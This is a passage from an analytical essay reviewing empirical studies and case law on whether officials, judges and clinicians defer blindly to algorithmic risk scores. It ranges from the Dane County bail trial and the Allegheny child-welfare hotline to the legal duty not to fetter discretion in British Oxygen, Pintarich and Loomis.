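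A small experiment with radiologists also found little sign that order matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases, or 36.1%. When it came after their own reading, they switched from a correct first answer to the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180, or 33.9%. The two figures measure slightly different errors, but the second shows that forming an opinion first did not protect these radiologists from bad advice.

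Software scores therefore influence people, but this does not seem to be mainly because they appear first on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues also found that participants often moved their risk estimate towards the software's figure but rarely changed their yes-or-no prediction to match it. A benefits official might similarly become more suspicious of a claim because of its score but still approve it. An agency that recorded only her decisions would not notice the influence, at least until a score changed her decision on a borderline claim.

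### Judging whether the tool is right

An official who checks only some recommendations needs to know which ones to check. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested whether people can tell which ones those are. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant estimated a probability for each of 40 people. A control group worked without software, and five other groups saw a software prediction in different forms, such as a bare number or a number with an explanation.

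Green and Chen scored each prediction by squaring its distance from the actual outcome and subtracting the result from 1. Someone who gives a 50% risk of default to a borrower who then repays scores 1 - 0.5², or 0.75. In the court task, people without the software averaged 0.750, people who saw its bare prediction averaged 0.774, and the software itself averaged 0.803. The advice helped, but people would have scored higher on average by copying it.

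Participants could not judge how well they or the software had done. More confident people did not perform better in any group, and they performed worse in two of the loan groups. Each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, so the software was more accurate for some participants than for others. Participants' ratings of its accuracy did not reflect these differences, and in three groups, people rated the software lower when it had been more accurate for them.

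Green and Chen also checked whether people relied on the software more when it was more accurate. They measured its influence as a fraction. If people without the software put a defendant's risk at 40%, the software puts it at 60%, and a participant who sees the software's estimate answers 50%, the participant has moved half the distance and the influence is 0.5. Ten groups across the two tasks had access to the software. Influence rose with the quality of the prediction in one group, showed no relation to quality in six, and fell as quality rose in three. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen split 554 people into a group that saw the software's predictions and a group that did not. Those who saw the predictions did worse than the software and could not judge its accuracy.

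Although these results worry people who expect human reviewers to catch a program's mistakes, the participants had little chance to catch any. The loan profiles contained the same seven facts that the software had used, and the court profiles added only race and gender. Participants had nothing like the employer's letter, which the housing software never read. In four of the five groups with software, they also never learned how a case turned out. They were like an official whose files give no hint of the system's errors. If she missed those errors, we would learn little about whether she was exercising judgement.

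The fifth group, which learned the outcome after each prediction, did worse than the group given only the number. After the first case, this feedback misled many participants into answering 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome was either yes or no.

The participants were still using their own judgement, but they accepted the software's unfavourable predictions more readily for black defendants than for white defendants. When its court prediction was higher than the unaided average, its influence in the bare-number group was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. If participants had merely copied the software, its influence would have been 1 for both. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same disparity and did not find it, so it may depend on the sample or the task.

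Online experiments of this kind are a poor guide to how carefully an official works. Participants in the study by Fogliato and colleagues spent a median of ten seconds on a case, including the time taken to answer. The researchers excluded about 900 of the 1,438 people who began the survey because they failed an attention check. The remaining participants were untrained and did not have a defendant in front of them.

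Participants in these experiments made predictions rather than decisions. Fogliato and colleagues analysed real sentencing decisions and found that they depended on the gravity of the crime as well as the risk of rearrest. Green and Chen suspect that showing people a risk score may lead them to concentrate on the part of a decision that a computer can predict. A judge affected in this way might check the score carefully and still neglect what punishment the crime deserves. An experiment that asks only for predictions cannot detect this neglect.

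### Objectivity and blame

The OECD's explanation for over-reliance, that people see machines as neutral, has less direct support from these experiments. One of Green and Chen's participants wrote, "i mostly trusted the algorithm to be more objective than i was." Others wrote that they ignored it. Green and Chen also cite earlier research in which people trusted an algorithm because the experimenters described it as accurate, although its output was random. But those people believed that the algorithm was accurate, which is different from believing that a machine is free of human bias.

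To isolate the effect of believing that computers are objective, an experimenter would give people identical advice and tell half of them that it came from a computer and the other half that it came from a colleague. None of the experiments above did this. Skitka's engine scenario set a computer against gauges, which are also machines. Dratsch and colleagues told every radiologist that the suggestions came from AI, so their results don't show whether a senior colleague's wrong suggestions would have misled the radiologists as often.

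Shared responsibility is a somewhat better supported explanation. Aviation Today reports that Skitka compares it to social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. People may treat a computer as a teammate and leave part of the work to it. In the simulator experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered this question after the task, so some may have been explaining behaviour that had another cause.

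If shared responsibility reduces effort, adding another person may not help. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to monitor the instruments. The pairs made as many errors of each kind as the individuals. A benefits agency that asks a second official to countersign every refusal may not double its chance of noticing a mistake, because each official may rely on the other as well as on the software.

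An official may check the advice, disagree with it, and still sign because she fears blame. She is not really open to deciding otherwise, so the strong claim about lost judgement could be true of her even though she reads every page.

The experiments provide almost no evidence of how often people defer to software because they fear blame. Green and Chen's participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy, and nobody asked them to justify departing from the software's advice. The students in the simulator risked nothing by ignoring the aid. People in these experiments therefore followed wrong advice without fearing blame for overruling it. An agency that promised never to punish a reasonable override might remove one cause of deference, but the experiments suggest that much of the deference would remain.

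### Reasons and bare scores

Many systems now give reasons for their advice, and a language model can write several persuasive paragraphs for any claim. An official might use the reasons to test the recommendation. But she might also feel that somebody has already thought about the case, and so check less than she would if she saw only a number.

Green and Chen tested a modest form of explanation by showing one group the software's prediction with a list of the features that had raised or lowered it. This group predicted no more accurately than the group that saw only the prediction. In the loan task, it was the only group that relied on the software more when the software's predictions were better. In the court task, this group and the prediction-only group both relied on the software less when its predictions were better. Green and Chen could not say why the explanation helped in only one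 task.

Explanations did more to protect the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment from wrong advice. In the last part of the experiment, the AI's recommendation came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows which areas of the image influenced it most. Radiologists followed wrong advice that they had seen first in 17.8% of altered cases, down from 36.1%, and gave up a correct answer in 17.2%, down from 33.9%. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential, so the radiologists had read the images twice before they saw the heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart, but some of the improvement may still have come from familiarity.

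Heatmaps may also be easier to check than prose. Although the researchers altered the recommendation, the heatmap still directed the radiologist to a particular part of the image. If she saw nothing there to justify the category, she had grounds to reject it. This agrees with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make advice easier to verify.

On this account, the reasons a language model gives could make checking either more or less common. Suppose it writes that a housing claimant declared £400 less income for March than her tax record shows, and names the two documents. The official can open both, and may find the employer's letter beside them. If it writes instead that the claim "shows a pattern of inconsistencies typical of under-reporting", the official has a fluent reason to refuse but no particular document to check. The second explanation could well make checking rarer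 than a bare score of 0.72 would, because the score at least leaves the official wondering why.

The feature lists and heatmaps don't test that prediction, because they don't contain a written argument. A fair test would give officials the same wrong recommendation, presented either as a bare score, with a fluent but vague reason, or with a reason that cites documents. Every file would include a document that exposes the error, and the experimenters would need to record who opened it as well as who accepted the advice.

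## How officials and judges use algorithmic advice

Judges and officials who see risk scores at work make decisions that affect people's liberty or income, unlike the students, pilots and radiologists in these experiments. Research on these judges and officials gives much less support to the idea of blind trust than the experiments do. Yet in at least two European systems, staff have almost never overridden the software.

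### Risk scores in American courts

American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial and, in some states, how to sentence them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these tools and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on such decisions. They also found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much.

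Their review distinguishes how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what judges do with its predictions. Only the last concerns blind trust. A tool could predict better than every judge and still have no effect on decisions because judges ignored it. A judge who gives a high-risk defendant a short sentence may accept the risk score but consider the crime minor.

To assess how judges use the scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw on laboratory experiments, comparisons of courts before and after they adopted a tool, and a randomised trial in Wisconsin. In one experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the software's advice. The before-and-after comparisons suggest a more than modest effect. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies put the odds ratio for incarceration at 0.63, which would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to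 about 39%. But the meta-analysis rated more than half of those studies at serious risk of bias, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the figure little weight and rely heavily on the Wisconsin trial for their conclusion.

The review was not systematic, and nearly all the research comes from the United States. Most of the tools are simple formulas based on a few facts, such as age and criminal record, that a judge already has in the file. Their scores may have little effect because they add little to what the judge already knows.

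In Pennsylvania, a risk tool may have had no effect because judges hardly used it. The legislature ordered a sentencing tool in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission took about a decade to produce one. The commission's first analysis found that the tool had no impact on sentences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes this to resistance from judges and others, changes the commission made in response, and problems with how the information reached judges. Because this is a case of disuse, it doesn't show how the same judges would treat a tool they had accepted.

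Judges in Virginia used their risk assessment tool but often overrode it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, estimated that if the judges had always followed the tool, the largest change would have been a relative rise in incarceration among defendants under 23. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to get high risk scores, but judges seem to have treated youth as a reason for leniency. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the tool's influence also fell over time, whereas it would have risen if judges had been growing complacent.

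### The Dane County trial

The randomised trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must pay cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

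*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the judge could accept, modify or ignore this recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA.

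The researchers worked out the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. They could therefore measure how often the judge agreed with the PSA without its help. The table uses the counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
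| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

An agreement rate of 75.5% might look like evidence of deference, but the judge reached the same answer as the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. Showing the recommendation added 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the effect is probably real but small. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. That figure matches the cases in which it was hidden.)

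The PSA's influence looks larger when measured only against the cases it could have changed. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA, and in about 24% when the judge did. If seeing the PSA never led the judge to decide against its recommendation, it reversed nearly one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have differed from it. The judge was still far from trusting the PSA blindly, and refused to set cash bail in almost half the cases in which the PSA recommended it.

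The overall use of cash bail barely changed, because the PSA led to more bail in some cases and less in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in how well the judge's decisions matched defendants' later behaviour.

These results count against the strong claim that a person who sees a score stops judging. They are less informative about the weak claim, because nobody recorded whether judges read the police officer's account less carefully when a PSA accompanied it. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, for which the researchers have all the information available to judges when they decided, but even that cannot show which pages a judge read.

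### What a trial with alternating cases can miss

The Dane County trial involved only one judge, who saw the PSA in even-numbered cases. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that such a trial may not measure what would happen if the judge had the PSA every day.

The usual analysis assumes that showing a score in one case does not affect the decision in another. But judges like to be consistent, so a judge who sees the score in only every second case may give it little weight. The judge might also learn from the scores which kinds of defendants the PSA rates as high-risk, and apply that knowledge to cases without a score. Either habit would make decisions with and without scores more alike, and the trial would underestimate the PSA's influence.

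Raji and Liu express the first habit as a formula. They define a judge's responsiveness as the probability of switching to the recommendation when the judge's own view differs from it. In their simplest version,

responsiveness = *b* + *a* × (share of earlier cases that came with a score),

where *b* is the judge's starting level and *a* is how strongly exposure raises it. Suppose *b* is 0.1, *a* is 0.4, and a judge who always followed the software would set bail 20 percentage points more often than one who never saw it. If scores accompany half the cases, responsiveness settles at 0.3 and the trial finds a rise of 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. If scores accompany every case, responsiveness reaches 0.5 and the rise is 10 points. The trial would have missed two-fifths of the effect.

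A trial that shows judges half the scores can also exaggerate the effect of showing them all, because a judge who can act on only so many warnings may respond to a smaller share of them as their number grows. Judges may also trust the software less after learning of its mistakes.

The original researchers tested whether showing the PSA in one case affected later decisions and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test only rearranged the order of the cases. The judge saw the PSA in half of them whatever the order, so the test could not have detected whether the share of cases with a PSA affects decisions. They recommend trials that also vary this share from judge to judge, for example by giving some judges a score in every case and others none.

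Their own evidence comes from mathematics and simulated decisions. When they reassigned the Dane County cases to simulated judges, the estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations show that the trial could mislead, but they don't show that it did, because the results depend on assumptions about how a judge would behave.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

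The most direct test of blind trust is to show officials wrong scores and see whether they follow them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally showed officials wrong scores when children's safety was at stake, which no agency could ethically do on purpose.

Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send a social worker to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each call from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it also displayed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later found that a technical fault had corrupted some of the inputs, often by returning zeros for events that were in the records.

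De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, and they left out calls that the law required staff to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to test whether staff noticed.

Among calls that displayed a score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate nearly 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the display blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever the correct score was. The later investigations suggest that the workers had noticed a real difference between the calls. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families in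 this range whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers also investigated roughly the same share whatever score appeared on the screen, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They resisted the mistaken label in the other 43% of cases, although that meant going to a supervisor. It is hard to tell how often they deferred to the mistaken label, because nobody knows how many of those families they would have investigated without it. The 57% rate is above the 45% average for all calls, but a call that nearly qualifies for the label is probably more worrying than an average one.

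Workers may have caught more of the scores that were too low because they still had the county's own records, where they could find a past incident that the software had counted as zero. The records might hold no such clue to an inflated score. Workers may also have feared overlooking a child in danger more than sending a social worker to a family that did not need one.

Workers did still use the tool. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%. They changed which families they investigated but still overrode many wrong scores, which is close to what an agency would want from decision support.

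A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the software should have calculated, but the correct calculation could itself be a poor guide to a particular child. The published rates are also averages, so some workers may have followed every score while their colleagues caught the errors.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People can also follow advice selectively, accepting it more readily when it fits what they already believe. This selective adherence is a different fault from blind trust because the person responds to something in the case, though it may be an irrelevant detail such as the claimant's surname.

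In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for both faults in the Netherlands. They told half the participants that the advice came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from human experts. The earlier experiments did not include this comparison.

Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed evaluation, while a colleague with a better score had the worst one. The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

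| Participants | Score came from an algorithm | Score came from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Neither group of citizens followed the algorithm significantly more often than they followed the experts, and the civil servants followed it less. Most participants relied on the written evaluation. The algorithm's scores had almost no effect in the first experiment, where participants who saw them were about as likely to dismiss the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, as the teacher with the lowest score.

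In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for half the participants. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname. This is weak evidence of selective adherence. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which they justify by having predicted the direction in advance. It also comes mostly from participants who believed human experts had produced the score. The share dismissing her rose from 6.2% to 12.9% in that group, and from 10.6% to 11.6% among those who believed the score came from an algorithm. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance, but the experiment provides little evidence that algorithmic advice brings out prejudice.

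The civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan surname (5.0% against 8.3%). They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, but concede that people may hide prejudice in a survey, especially one run by a panel with links to the government.

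These experiments made contrary evidence unusually easy to use. The written evaluation appeared next to the score, as the gauge readings did in Skitka's engine-fire scenario, where the bias also disappeared. Civil servants who had to open three documents to find the same information might behave differently. The participants were also making decisions about teachers in an invented school, which was not part of their job.

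For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a man convicted of a drug offence. The cases differed only in whether the man was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file contained a risk assessment.

Without a risk assessment, judges were less likely to lock up a poorer man (45.8%) than an affluent one (59.5%), according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. With one, they were more likely to lock up the poorer man (61.2% against 44.4%). The researchers suggest that, to a judge, poverty may partly excuse a past crime but may also seem to make another crime more likely, and that a risk assessment draws attention to future crime.

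If the researchers had not varied the man's wealth, they would have seen almost no effect from the assessment, because the average of the two rates is 52.7% without it and 52.8% with it. Some of the "modest" effects in the research on courts could hide similar changes, in which one group of defendants gains about as much as another loses.

The researchers chose a borderline case because judges have the most freedom there, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of real courts in Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider a pretrial risk score in 2011. Judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one, so prejudice can enter a decision when a judge overrides the score.

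### Two systems that staff rarely overrode

Spain's Interior Ministry has run a system called VioGén since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers questions about the case. The software then assigns a risk level, which determines what protection she receives. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases.

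From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a computer-assisted interview, and the profile determined what help each person could get. People in the third profile, who were rated furthest from finding work, could get very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019.

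Clerks changed only 0.6% of the profiles, so more than 99 in 100 unemployed people in Poland kept the profile that the computer had assigned. This also limits how many errors the clerks can have corrected. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, they corrected at most about one error in eight. Nobody knows the true error rate, but any system that sorts people on the basis of a short interview is probably wrong in more than 0.6% of cases.

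The figures don't show that the clerks and police officers had stopped judging, since they may have agreed with the software out of conviction as well as deference. An officer who considers a woman's risk level too high has no way to record it, so the 95% may include cases in which the officer disagreed. Officers and clerks also enter the answers from which the software calculates its result. An officer who believes that a woman is in serious danger may settle a doubtful answer in the way that raises her score. The ministry's statistics will count that case as agreement with the software, even though the officer exercised judgement.

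Neither figure comes with a comparison to decisions made without the software's advice, as in Dane County. The 95% would reflect little influence if Spanish officers would have reached the software's level in 90% of cases without seeing it, but very large influence if they would have reached it in only 60%.

### Why the findings differ

The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, such as finding an aircraft fault or a disease in a scan, where a correct answer already exists. Evidence that people reject algorithms comes mostly from predictions about what others will do, which nobody can get right every time. A judge who knows that a prediction could be wrong may feel freer to disagree with it. But officers rarely depart from VioGén's predictions, so the kind of task cannot be the whole explanation.

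Training and experience probably matter too. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and they knew how to read the raw records. Staff who start after a tool arrives may never learn that skill. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) compared people recruited online with 54 students and practitioners of data science, criminology or social work. The second group predicted reoffending more accurately with the software's help. However, both groups moved their predictions towards the software's, so expertise did not remove its influence.

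A heavy workload could plausibly make officials less likely to catch wrong scores, but there is little direct evidence that it does. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that the hotline workers had time to inspect the records, while critics of the Polish scheme complained that clerks had too little time to question a profile. Nobody has compared the time spent per case in the two places, or given similar officials different caseloads and counted how many wrong scores they caught.

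Overriding the algorithm was also easier for some officials than for others. The judge in Dane County could simply ignore the PSA, but critics in Poland said that clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile. Such obstacles do not always stop people. The hotline workers declined to investigate a third of the calls with a mandatory label, even though each refusal required a supervisor's approval. Whether the supervisor treats such a request as normal work or as a sign of trouble may matter more than the requirement itself.

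The studies may differ most in how researchers measured deference. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the advice, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what staff did when the advice was wrong, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc paired the advice with contrary evidence. VioGén and the Polish profiles have only a raw rate of agreement, which is the weakest of these measures and produces the most alarming numbers. Spain could learn more by having officers record their own view of the risk, for a random sample of reports, before the software displayed its level. The woman would receive the higher of the two levels of protection, so the test would not withhold protection from anyone.

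## Public law and the duty to exercise judgement

Public law, which governs how officials use their powers, has long required the person who holds the power to make a decision to actually exercise it. A court reviewing an official's decision has to settle whether that person did so, whereas researchers measure how far a score changes decisions. Data protection law now has its own tests of human involvement, but this older duty applies whether or not a computer took part.

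The argument that an official breaches the duty by always confirming a computer's recommendation has four steps:

1. The law gives a choice to a particular person or office.
2. Making that choice requires considering the case and being open to more than one result.
3. An official who always adopts the system's output does not do this.
4. She has therefore not exercised the power, even if she signed the decision and the result was right.

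For a century, courts have required officials to keep an open mind, so the requirement has strong authority. Evidence that a particular official lacked an open mind is often hard to get. The conclusion is the least settled part of the argument, and in an Australian judgment that bears on it, the rule helped the tax office rather than the taxpayer.

### Rules and open minds

The argument applies only where the law leaves a choice. If a statute requires an agency to pay housing benefit to anyone below a certain income, the official must establish the claimant's income but has no choice about what follows. A claimant whom the agency wrongly refuses can simply prove her income. Under other statutes, an official "may" do something, which gives the official a choice that lawyers call a discretion. An official fetters her discretion when she treats a rule, a policy or someone else's view as settling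 the matter.

The classic British authority on fettering is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A 1966 Act provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial plant, normally at 20% of the cost. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders in three years, so grants at that rate would have brought it more than £800,000. But each cylinder cost about £20, and the Board had a rule against grants for items that cost less than £25.

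The company lost its argument that the Board could not tie itself to a rule in this way. Lord Reid, with whom three of the other four judges simply agreed, saw nothing wrong with a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". He thought a large authority that had dealt with many similar applications would almost certainly develop one. But a decision-maker must not "shut his ears to an application" and has to be "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". This does not require an oral hearing, and the Board had met the duty because its officials had carefully considered everything that British Oxygen put to them.

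Lord Reid's test allows a good deal of automation. For example, a housing agency might have the power to cancel a debt if recovering it would be unfair. Its policy might be that staff recover every debt the software marks "recover", unless the debtor raises something the software did not take into account. This policy resembles the £25 rule and is probably lawful as long as staff read what debtors send them. If they stop reading it, the policy becomes a fetter on the agency's discretion, even if its wording stays the same.

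British Oxygen also knew the rule and could argue against it. A debtor who has never seen her score, or does not know which facts went into it, cannot tell what would count as new. An agency that wants to rely on Lord Reid's test would therefore do well to tell people what the software considers.

The remaining judge, Viscount Dilhorne, had doubts about the duty to listen. He thought it "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" for the Board to consider applications that its policy bound it to refuse, though people could still ask it to change the policy. On his view, an agency might keep an open mind about its software in general and never look at an individual file, which would remove most of the legal objection to blind trust. But he did not need to decide the point, because the Board had considered the company's application. A majority of the judges agreed with Lord Reid's speech.

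German administrative courts take a more direct approach and treat a failure to exercise discretion as an error in itself (*Ermessensnichtgebrauch*). An authority typically makes this error when it believes that the law obliges it to refuse, although it actually has a choice. The refusal is then unlawful even if the authority could have properly exercised its discretion and still refused. An official who thinks she has to follow the software, perhaps because a manager told her so, makes a similar mistake, even if she doesn't trust the software at all.

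### Handing the choice to someone else

An official can also keep the formal power to decide while letting someone else make the decision. In the English case of *H. Lavender and Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company appealed to the housing minister for planning permission to extract minerals from farmland. He refused because his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object, and the agriculture minister had objected. The judge quashed the refusal. The housing minister could give his colleague's view great weight, but he had treated it as a veto, so the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that Parliament had given to the housing minister.

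Zerilli and colleagues apply both ideas to automation bias. They explain that British administrative law prohibits an official from blindly following departmental policy without considering the decision at hand. It also requires a minister's power to stay with the minister or the department's employees, unless legislation expressly or impliedly permits delegation to outsiders. They suggest that officials who succumb to automation bias may fetter their discretion by deferring to an in-house algorithm, or improperly delegate it to the company that developed the software.

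Whether an agency built its software or bought it seems to matter less than who set the standard for acting on its output and whether an official can depart from that standard. Suppose a company supplies a program that puts the risk of error in a claim at 0.72. If the agency tests the program, learns what the figure means and decides that staff should look closely at any claim above 0.6, the threshold looks like the agency's own policy. If the company chose 0.6 and nobody at the agency knows why, the company has in effect decided how much suspicion a claimant must attract before she loses her benefit, which looks much more like delegation.

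Zerilli and colleagues cite no judgment that has applied these principles to automation bias. They looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada, and found that questions of fair procedure arising from automation bias had not been a major concern in any of them. They expect more litigation over public-sector algorithms, so their argument is best read as a forecast of what a court would decide. The forecast is reasonable, because a judge who decided otherwise would have to explain why a minister may not surrender his choice to another minister but may surrender it to a program.

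Their practical advice is in tension with their legal argument. They recommend that organisations effectively bar staff from interfering with a machine's output where the machine clearly performs better than people, because interference can make the results worse. This causes no legal difficulty for a task such as adding up income. But if a statute gives an official a discretion, an agency that bars her from departing from the software deliberately stops her from exercising it, which is also the unintended effect of automation bias. The agency would need Parliament to change the statute first.

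### A letter that nobody read

On this argument, an official who never considered the case has not exercised her power at all. The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) gives this some support, although it concerned a form letter, not a recommendation.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which it could do if, for example, special circumstances made this fair and reasonable. An official named Ian Celantano discussed the debt with both men. He then typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. The letter described this "payout figure" as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time.

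Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He told the court he had made no decision about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. In May 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very small part of it. Pintarich replied that the letter had already cancelled nearly all of it, and that the office could not decide the same question twice.

Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, thought that Pintarich had read the letter in the natural way, but they still ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the letter to express. According to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the High Court, Australia's highest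 court, refused to hear an appeal, and the tax office has since endorsed the majority's view.

Under the judgment, an official who clicks "confirm" without thinking can still make a decision. Celantano did not know what his letter said about interest, whereas an official who follows a recommendation to refuse knows that she is refusing and means to do so. She has reached a conclusion, even if she reasoned poorly. The trial judge had used a stricter standard, under which a decision required deliberation, assessment or analysis, and an official who blindly follows a recommendation might well not meet it. The majority repeated his finding, but their own test requires only a mental process that ends in a conclusion.

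Kerr, the third judge, would have treated the tax office's letter as binding. In his view, whether an official has made a decision depends on whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job and had the authority to do it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a text with a mistake, and signs it without checking. Even a court's order remains an order if it fails to express what the judge intended, and courts have a procedure for correcting such slips.

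He also thought that the majority's test was becoming out of date. Several Australian departments already relied on computers to make decisions in bulk and involved people only if someone sought a review. Some statutes, including the Business Names Registration Act 2011, treated a computer program's decision as the agency's own. A general test that required a human mental process for every decision would fit these decisions badly.

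The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but expected such situations to be rare. Kerr doubted this, given how much automated and human decision-making now depend on each other. He worried most about agencies that make a promise and later go back on it by citing what an official was thinking.

Kerr's concern is serious for decision support. In the hypothetical housing example, the software leaves 865 of 1,000 claims unflagged, and staff might approve all of them without much thought. If such an approval does not count as a decision, the agency could reopen any of these claims years later by having the official testify that she had not properly considered it. The claimants could not contradict her. The state would then benefit from its own carelessness under a doctrine meant to protect people from unthinking officials.

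Kerr's approach would still hold careless officials to account. He distinguished valid decisions from merely "purported" ones, which often have practical effect until a court sets them aside. A claimant refused without proper consideration could still challenge the decision because the official fettered her discretion, and a claimant with an unconsidered approval could usually rely on it. The second claimant's protection would be incomplete, since an agency can sometimes treat its own legally flawed decision as void. The tax office chose not to make that argument against Pintarich. Even so, calling an unconsidered decision unlawful makes a stronger case against blind trust than saying that no decision exists.

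### Loomis and the secret score

American courts have dealt with the issue more directly, because a Wisconsin judge mentioned a risk score when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His file included a report from COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

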